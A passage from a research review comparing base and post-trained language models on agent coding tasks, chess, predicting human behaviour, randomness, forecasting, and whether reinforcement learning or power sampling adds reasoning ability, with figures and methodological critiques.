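Yu and colleagues found even lower scores. Apart from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, all five base models they tested without an opening solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified. One of the models that scored zero was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version scores 80.6%. In another test, they gave base models a much longer opening. They took a strong model's successful run, cut it just before the edit that made the tests pass, and allowed the base model up to three steps to finish. With eight attempts at each of 98 such runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base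 succeeded on 68.4%, and Nemotron-Ultra-Base, which had also scored zero without an opening, on 58.2%. These results show that the models could often write a correct fix, but not that they could have solved the tasks alone, because the strong model had already done most of the investigation.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also recorded zeros for base models in *CONTRACTBENCH*, which tests whether an agent can use items from a web service, such as a signed download link, before they expire and without altering a character. Each model attempted 33 tasks three times, and all ten models listed as base failed all 99 attempts. One of them was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, whose post-trained version succeeded 56.6% of the time. From pairs like this, Wang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that models acquire the skill during post-training.

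Their own explanation for the zeros undermines this conclusion. They write that base models lack a chat template and a format for calling tools, so the models produced text unconnected to the task's tools. A model that never makes a proper call can neither preserve nor corrupt a link. With ASAP's log format, the same Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 21.9% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 33.0% in OpenHands. Those are different tasks, and the model might have done badly on ContractBench in any format, but its zero there is not evidence of how well it handles links.

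Post-training was not enough for success either. The post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen2.5-32B also scored zero, as did the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3.5-4B made valid calls but stopped after one or two failures. Phi-4, one of the ten supposed base models, is probably a chat model too, because Microsoft did not release the base version, and the identifier Wang and colleagues give is for the public release.

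### Agent logs in pretraining

Yu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored above zero because it was familiar with agent formats, not because it was better at coding. A base model can become familiar with these formats before post-training. Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as only pretrained, but the model card adds that training covered the chat template's special markers, to make later fine-tuning more efficient.

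Some developers also include agent logs in mid-training, a stage between the main part of pretraining and post-training. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes adding synthetic agent logs on a large scale, and *GLM-5* (2026) giving them more weight in the later stages. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that models need such data because ordinary training text doesn't preserve the loop of acting and observing the result. By contrast, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pretraining data for NVIDIA's Nemotron models contain almost no agent interactions. This is consistent with the three Nemotron base models scoring zero in Yu and colleagues' test.

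Qin and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-parameter model over five stages of training. Its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified was 10.2% after the second stage, before any training on agent logs, and 27.3% after the third, which introduced them. But the third stage also lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. An agent's log can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, so the longer texts alone could have raised the score a great deal. Two further stages, with more logs and texts of up to 256,000 tokens, raised it only to 30.7%.

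The share of the model's runs that produced a usable code edit rose from 36.3% at the end of the second stage to 63.9% in the third. Whichever change was responsible, its main effect wasn't on the format of the tool calls, since 97.1% of them were already valid at the end of the second stage.

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of agent logs from the effect of text length. They gave a Nemotron base model 100 billion tokens of mid-training, once with agent logs and once without, and used texts of up to 256,000 tokens both times. They then fine-tuned both versions and the original model in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the version with logs scored 63.5%, the version without logs 60.5% and the original 59.7%. The logs therefore raised the score by only 3 points. The difference may have been larger before fine-tuning, which concentrated on agent tasks and probably taught the other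 two models much of what they would have learned from the logs.

Agent logs in pretraining raise the same problem as chat transcripts: if a base model was trained on many of them, its score shows less about what ordinary text can teach. The 10.2% that Qin and colleagues' model scored before it was trained on any logs is better evidence, although its training data already included instructions and the test supplied the first three steps.

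## Tasks on which chat models do worse: chess, human behaviour and variety

Post-training made models much better at computer tasks, but it seems to make them worse at some other tasks. The best-studied examples are playing chess from a game record, predicting what people will do, and giving varied or random answers. A chat model may score low on such a task because post-training destroyed an ability, because the chat format makes the ability harder to use, or because training for another goal replaced one behaviour with another. The explanation seems to differ from task to task.

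### A completion model that could play chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that developers used through the Completions interface. Slatton (2023) reported almost immediately that it played chess at about 1800 on the Elo scale, roughly the level of a good club player. On this scale, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)),

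where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player with a lead of 400 points should therefore score about 0.91 per game.

The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1700 and lost to it at one rated 2000. In Slatton's earlier tests, the chat model GPT-4 had lost badly to a very weak chess program, even when the prompt described the board and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Slatton concluded that training on human feedback was the problem, and that the "pure completion model" could play.

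But OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. The comparison was between two post-trained models that took prompts in different formats, and OpenAI had not disclosed how their training data differed.

The prompt that worked was a game record in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for chess games. A PGN record lists the players, their ratings and the result in headers, then gives the moves. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) used headers for a game between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. The software sent the model these headers and all the moves so far, and the model supplied the next move. This is continuation priming, because the natural continuation of such a record is a strong player's move.

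Carlini found that the model predicted likely moves rather than picking the strongest ones. When White opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model brought out Black's king too. This was a terrible move but a good prediction, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often join in.

Carlini also tested the model on chess puzzles. The same position can arise from a sensible game or from a legal but absurd series of moves, and the model solved only about half as many puzzles when the position came from absurd moves. It may have treated those moves as evidence of weak players and predicted weak play, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

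### How large was the difference?

The largest early test, reported in *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023), had four OpenAI models play Stockfish at various strengths and counted every illegal move as a loss.

| Model | Interface | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
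| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | none |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 98% | none |

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 391 points above GPT-4, so it should score about 0.90 per game against it. Its rating rose to 1742 when the software always chose the most probable token, and fell to 1519 at a temperature of 0.8.

The 16% figure makes the model look less reliable than it was. In 53 of the 70 games with an illegal move, the model wrote "1-0" or the start of it, which is the notation for a win by White. It was nearly always playing Black when it did this, usually in a hopeless position, so it was continuing the game record as if Black had resigned. Most of the other errors were unfinished moves or the beginnings of comments. Only about 1.4% of all games contained a move that broke the rules of chess, whereas GPT-4's illegal moves mostly did break them.

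The model made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games that began with ten random moves. Such openings quickly lead to positions unlike those in ordinary games, so the model wasn't just repeating games from memory.

Acher called the results the first solid evidence that chat training makes GPT worse at a well-defined task. However, text-davinci-003 used the completion interface too and could hardly finish a game, so the interface alone was not enough to make a model play well. The chat models also got different prompts from the completion models. When Acher gave the chat models a game record, they tended to explain the game instead of playing. Acher then told them to act as a grandmaster and sent each move as a separate message, a format unlike the game records from which a model would learn chess.

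It is also unclear how much the headers contributed. Acher tried a second set with different names and a less prestigious event, and the model's rating hardly changed (1752 against 1742). But the second set still listed player ratings of 2737 and 2612, so both sets described a game between elite players. Carlini thought the ratings made little difference but did not test this. So neither showed that high ratings in the prompt improve a model's play.

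### Data and format

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play chess against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Each model got the same query, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Rauno notes in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* that other model families showed no comparable gap between their base and chat models.

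Dynomight considered four explanations:

1. Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
2. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from more chess games.
3. Some transformer architectures are better suited to chess than others.
4. Different kinds of training data compete with each other.

If the first explanation were right, large open base models should have played well, but they didn't. A reader of Rauno's post objected that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction instead of a document to continue, which could have lowered their scores.

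A week later, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes the two changes that helped most. Dynomight put three examples in the prompt, each with a list of moves and a valid reply, and had the model repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one.

The repetition puts a game record into the model's own reply, so the next move continues that record. It also gives the model more tokens to work out the position, and Dynomight's result doesn't show which effect matters more. Three examples are far too few to teach the game, so GPT-4o must have had most of the ability already.

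Other evidence also suggests that chat models keep some ability to play chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT could play at about 1000 Elo with a good prompt, although its play broke down after 20 to 30 moves. Dynomight read a tweet as saying that fine-tuning on 100 examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If that is right, the chat version had kept the ability, but a reading of a tweet is weak evidence.

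OpenAI's training data probably explain where the ability came from. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's pretraining data included PGN games, but only from players rated 1800 or higher. According to *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, 4% of the documents that the base model davinci-002 wrote from an empty start were chess games, as were 1% of those from babbage-002. Chess games are short, so their share of the tokens would be lower. If the other documents were four times as long on average, 4% of documents would be about 1% of tokens:

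0.04 × 1 / (0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 4) ≈ 0.01.

That would still be a lot of chess. The filter could also explain why the model played well whether or not the headers contained famous names, because the model had seen few games between weak players.

Other companies' base models probably played badly because they had learned little chess from their training data, so there was little skill for post-training to hide. But training data can't explain GPT-4o's improvement, since Dynomight changed only the prompt. Most plausibly, OpenAI's models learned chess in pretraining, and the ordinary chat format made the ability hard to reach.

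More recent chat models still make illegal moves. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher describes a four-move sequence that led both versions of GPT-5 to play one, though this is a single example. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary credited to Claude itself, reports that Claude Opus chose a legal move only 8% of the time, or 73% when given a list of the legal moves. Three years earlier, over 99% of GPT-4's moves in Acher's games were legal, so the 8% probably has more to do with how the test presented positions than with a decline in chess ability. Even with the list, over a quarter of the moves were illegal, so working out the legal moves can't have been the only problem. Neither test included a base model.

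### Predicting what people will do

A model that predicts moves in chess records mostly needs to predict good ones, but a model that predicts people must sometimes predict bad answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiment transcripts containing nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed and R if it didn't. One person pressed R for "seaplane", the kind of mistake a model must allow for even if it knows English well.

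The model reads the instructions, the questions and the person's earlier responses. The researchers then record the probability it gives to the response that the person made next. The score is

average of −log(probability of the person's response),

so lower is better. Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions post-trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images.

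The base model predicted people's behaviour slightly better in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. If two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.11 means a random score from the better set beats a random one from the other about 53% of the time.

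One possible explanation is that chat models are overconfident. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. A base model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average score of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A chat model that gives A a probability of 0.95 scores 0.93, which is worse. But both models give A the higher probability, so both predict the right choice 70% of the time. Overconfidence alone would therefore not change this kind of accuracy. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate, so the option they rated most likely must have changed in some cases.

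The chat template doesn't explain the gap either. The main results come from plain transcripts, and even the chat models got their best scores from these and did worse with their own templates.

The gap has widened in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap can grow even if chat models also improve, as long as they improve more slowly.

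Post-training worsened predictions of human behaviour most in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce human shortcuts and biases, while training for reasoning rewards correct answers. For example, players may have to guess two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses between 0 and 100. The normative answer, meaning what players ought to guess, is 0, because any higher average would lead everyone to guess lower. The descriptive answer, meaning what people do guess, is usually much higher, so a model that answers 0 solves the problem but predicts most people's guesses badly.

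Binz and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart's *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), as also finding that human-like biases tend to give way to more rational behaviour in models with more extensive post-training. They cite another study in which base models predicted people's reading times better than instruction-tuned ones did.

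Describing the participant did not help. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with an interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details where available. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and was just as small for base models. This may be because the transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, which are probably better evidence of what they will do next than age or nationality.

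Post-training can also make models better at predicting people. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on part of the Psych-201 data, improved even in experiments outside its training set, with an average gain of 0.28. The loss in ordinary chat models therefore seems to come from training for a different goal. It is less clear whether chat models could still predict people well if prompted differently. None of the prompts explicitly asked them to predict common mistakes, and doing so might reduce the gap.

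### Variety and randomness

Chat models also tend to repeat themselves. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base and post-trained models on random numbers, creative writing and games such as rock-paper-scissors. The base models did better. Post-trained models picked the number 7 too often and became almost fully predictable in some game situations, which an opponent could exploit. Their writing was pleasant but less original. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

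Less varied answers are a drawback if someone wants fifty different story ideas or a simulated population whose members don't all agree, but they may be an advantage for a medical question. Post-training that rewards a single good reply does not reward variety across replies.

Training can restore some variety. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 chat models to draw random numbers from stated distributions. (Their "Base" label refers to the released chat models, so the study has no base models in the usual sense.) One of their two methods works as follows:

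1. List the valid answers and the probability that each should have.
2. Work out what these imply for every token. If the answers are 10, 12 and 20, each with probability 1/3, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 2/3. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 or 2 with equal probability.
3. Train the model to match those token probabilities.

The other method trains on randomly drawn answers. Both methods typically cut the error to between a half and a quarter of its former level, even for kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. Training also had effects outside mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues made 102 requests, such as naming a random city or animal, and sampled each model 100 times per request. The table compares four models before and after training with the first method. "Novelty" is a score for replies that are both different and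 useful, and "general ability" combines five standard tests on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Chat model | Distinct answers | Novelty | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8% → 40.1% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9% → 49.1% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% → 73.0% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% → 18.8% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 0.48 → 0.46 |

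Gemma-3-27B gave about six different answers in a hundred tries before the training and about forty afterwards. The share of distinct answers rose significantly in 8 of the 12 models, but more variety wasn't always useful, as GPT-OSS-20B's novelty score shows. The most consistent decline was in arithmetic, perhaps because the models had practised giving short answers without any reasoning.

The first method worked after only a few hundred training steps, which suggests that the models had kept much of what they needed. But some of the skill may have been new rather than restored, since ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to draw from a stated distribution either. Fine-tuning the matching base models in the same way would help settle this.

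### Why a chat model may not reproduce base behaviour

Gwern has argued that when a chat model imitates a base model, its outputs may not have the base model's distribution, even if individual texts look right. This is a serious objection to the idea that a chat model could simply imitate a base model if post-training mostly changes a model's defaults.

If fine-tuning changes which of two answers is more likely, changing the temperature can't undo it. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, while its chat version gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At temperature T, the chat model's odds in favour of B are 9^(1/T), which always exceed 1, so B stays more likely. In line with this, Baldelli and colleagues found no temperature at which the untrained chat models matched the fine-tuned ones on both the validity of the numbers and their distribution.

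Removing the chat template isn't enough either. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, prompted eight pairs of base and chat models to describe themselves. Another model checked the replies for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and for claims to have feelings or experiences.

| | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
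| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Without the template, the chat models gave fewer disclaimers, but still three times as many as the base models. Their rate of claiming experience rose from below that of the base models to almost three times as high. The format clearly changed what the models wrote, but removing the template did not make them behave like base models. These results concern how the models describe themselves rather than what they can do, so they support Gwern's objection only by analogy.

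### Confidence and forecasts

Calibration can also mean that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that base GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training made it much less so. A model's calibration can get worse without the model getting fewer answers right, which is consistent with the two versions' nearly equal exam scores.

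Forecasting tests both confidence and judgement. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 simulated epidemics, each as a bare list of 60 numbers from the period of rapid growth. The models continued each list for up to 210 steps, a period in which a public-health intervention made cases peak and fall in the simulations. The controls were 100 series that grew in a straight line and never crashed.

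They drew ten continuations per series and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|,

where y is the true outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. If a forecast always gives the same number, the score is just its distance from the truth. Wild guesses are expensive, even when they are rare. A forecast with a 90% chance of being exactly right and a 10% chance of being a million too high scores 100,000 − 90,000 = 10,000.

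The table gives the median error at 210 steps and the share of epidemics for which the chat model's error was at least ten times the base model's.

| Model size | Epidemics, base | Epidemics, chat | Chat at least 10 times worse | Straight line, base | Straight line, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The chat models continued the rapid growth too far, sometimes to physically impossible numbers. This affected many epidemics in the smaller model but hardly changed its median error, while it raised the larger model's median error 34-fold. Size also mattered, since the larger base model did worse than the smaller one. At 16 steps, before the continued growth had caused large forecast errors, post-training had no such effect.

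The chat models did about as well as the base models on the straight-line series, so they were able to continue a plain list of numbers even though that isn't their usual format. Merrill and colleagues also warn that the harm can't be attributed to human feedback in particular, because post-training includes several steps. They cite one similar earlier result, in which the chat version of Llama-2 did worse than its base model on other time series.

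Their wider tests suggest that models can have the relevant knowledge without using it. These tests used ordinary prompts and no base models, and more capable models again tended to make worse forecasts for series that grew explosively and then turned. Naming the country and start date reversed this pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four models asked about the same episodes recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

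So the chat models probably still encoded the fact that epidemics end. Post-training seems to have made Llama-3.1 follow trends more firmly, which does little harm when a trend stays linear but causes large errors when growth is exponential and then reverses. Merrill and colleagues did not test whether a better prompt would make the chat versions match the base models on the simulated epidemics.

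### Naming an anonymous author

Some users of base models say that a model has named the author of an unsigned text after a few paragraphs. This is plausible, because knowing who is writing makes it easier to predict what comes next. A chat model might recognise the author just as well but decline to name a private person, in which case its training would have blocked the answer without removing the ability.

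Such stories are anecdotes, and people are more likely to share correct guesses than wrong ones. Suppose a model always names the best-known blogger on the text's topic and is right 5% of the time. Someone who tries it on twenty texts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one correct guess (1 − 0.95^20).

A proper measurement would use texts written after the model's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have memorised them. It would fix the list of texts in advance, count every wrong guess, and include little-known writers as well as famous ones. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers could give both the same list of possible authors and compare the probability each model assigns to each name. They could then count refusals separately from failures to recognise the author.

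## Sampling a base model harder: does training for reasoning add ability?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has made models much better at mathematics and programming. According to the sharpening hypothesis, it does this by moving probability towards answers that the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. If that is right, sampling the base model often enough, or cleverly enough, should produce the same answers without further training.

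### Why training might only sharpen

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of the studies below, has the model attempt each problem several times. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The training software then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group,

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

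If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. So the model learns mostly from problems it can already solve some of the time. This makes sharpening plausible but doesn't establish it, because practice on easier problems could also help with harder ones.

### More attempts for the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training at values of k up to 1,024. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and six tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a difficult competition for US high-school students. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without solved examples.

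The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the percentage solved for 821 other Omni-MATH problems and for Math-500.

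| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | Math-500, pass@1 | Math-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps of training, the model solved almost three times as many Omni-MATH problems as the base model on one attempt, but its score with 256 attempts (pass@256) was 5 percentage points lower. The evidence that training added no ability is stronger than the evidence that it removed some. After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly changed. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on Omni-MATH, about the same as the base model, and slightly above it on Math-500. The decline seems to come mainly from longer training, and it may mean only that the model became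 less likely to solve some problems rather than unable to solve them.

The results on individual problems also fit the sharpening hypothesis. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from, which was already instruction-tuned, solved all but one of those. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model.

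Imitating a much stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and it beat the base model at every value of k. So post-training can extend the range of problems a model solves. The dispute is about whether learning from its own attempts can also do this.

### Could the base model be guessing?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of finding the right answer within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. A model that had narrowed the answer down to a few dozen candidates would do much better, even if it couldn't solve the problem. A base model's more varied output would give it an advantage here, as probably happened on MedCalc.

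Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Of the hard problems left, the base model had a valid solution to 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model to 4 of 6. So lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes, though six problems is a very small sample.

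It isn't always obvious whether a solution counts as valid. Yue and colleagues print one base-model answer as correct even though it gets two sums wrong. In a problem about the things a town's residents own, the model sets up the right equation but writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The method is clearly right, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

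Programming problems are better evidence because guessing hardly ever works on them. The pattern was the same as in mathematics, although the starting models had already had some post-training.

### Power sampling

Taking hundreds of samples is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for a way to get a trained model's accuracy from a base model in a single answer. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, they reasoned, software should be able to sharpen it directly. They proposed drawing whole answers with

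new probability ∝ (base model's probability of the whole answer)^α,

where α is greater than 1. This makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less so.

Lowering the temperature also applies a power, but to one token at a time, so it can make a token less likely when a power applied to complete answers would make it more likely. Suppose an answer starts with either token A or token B. Token A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. Token B has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.2. With α = 2, the answer starting with A has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and the three starting with B have a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. A's share rises to 0.16/0.28, or 57%. Squaring only the first token's probabilities gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so A's share falls to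 31%.

| | A's share, α = 2 | A's share, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power applied to whole answers | 57% | 84% |
| Power applied token by token | 31% | 16% |

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the size of this difference for any two tokens. If B has n equally likely continuations and A has one, the odds in favour of A are n^(α−1) times higher under power sampling than under low temperature. Here n = 3, so the odds are 3 times higher for α = 2 and 27 times higher for α = 4. Power sampling can therefore favour a token that leads to one likely line of reasoning over a more common token that leads to many unlikely ones.

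Calculating the new probabilities exactly would mean adding up the weights of every possible answer, which nobody can do. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new)). Here p is the base model's probability of the text, q(new) is the chance that the rewriting step would turn the old text into the new one, and q(old) is the chance of the reverse.
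4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is finished or reaches 3,072 tokens.

None of these steps checks whether the answer is right. Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared the results with those of models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, so it tests the trained models outside the subject of their training. Scores are percentages for a single answer.

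| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Math-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

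On Math-500, power sampling brought the two Qwen models to within 4 points of the trained versions, and on HumanEval it beat them. It also kept more variety in its answers. With several attempts per problem on Math-500, it solved more problems than the GRPO model, and it matched the base model when allowed many attempts. But each answer took about nine times as many tokens as usual.

Much of the improvement came from low temperature alone, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on Math-500. The largest gap, 73.2% against 13.4%, is for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a chat model that GRPO had made worse at programming, so it mostly reflects a training run that went badly. The two Qwen models have identical scores for ordinary sampling on HumanEval and on GPQA, a set of science questions, which may be a copying error.

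### Power sampling on harder problems

Two papers from October 2026 tested these claims. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used harder problems and allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives single-answer scores in percent for two base models and for the versions the team trained with GRPO. "Greedy" means always taking the most probable token.

| Model and test | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
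|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Math-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Math-500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling still helped a little on Math-500, but on AIME it did no better than greedy decoding and scored 6 to 14 points below the trained models. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the differences between the sampling methods could be due to chance. Long answers seem to have contributed to the poor AIME results. Under power sampling, 22.4% of AIME responses had no final answer, up from 12.2%, and 13.1% ended in repetition, up from 6.7%. A phrase is easy to predict after it has been repeated several times, so repetitive text can have a high probability.

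Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the existing methods sample from the power distribution. With α = 4, the Metropolis–Hastings procedure rarely accepts a rewrite unless the new text is more probable, so it works like a search for likely answers. A later method that develops many partial answers in parallel has a similar problem, because nearly all the weight soon falls on a few of them.

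A much simpler search worked about as well as the parallel sampler. Talwar and colleagues had the Qwen2.5-7B base model write 16 answers at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, the software kept the four most probable partial answers and replaced the other twelve with copies of them. This search scored 70.0% on Math-500, compared with 70.6% for the parallel sampler and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

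Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on Math-500, up from 75.4% at low temperature, and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 35.1%. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct gained 2 points on Math-500 and nothing on GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B, the only true base model in the study, began giving answers that were far too short. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole answer, and raising that probability to the fourth power makes the penalty much larger. Talwar and colleagues conclude that an accurate version of power sampling beats low temperature only when the model already suits the task. This is a reasonable reading, but three models are too few to establish a firm rule.

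### Likely answers and correct answers

The AIME results don't refute the sharpening hypothesis, because power sampling favours answers the base model already finds probable, while reinforcement learning favours answers that are rewarded. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer to a problem a probability of 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6. Squaring the probabilities makes the wrong answer 36 times as likely as the correct one, instead of 6 times. If training that rewards correctness instead multiplies the correct answer's weight by 50 and leaves the others alone, that answer's probability rises to 5/(5 + 0.9), or 85%. This is still reweighting, because the base model could already give the correct answer.

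Tomihari and Sato make the connection exact. When training also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β, the best possible result is

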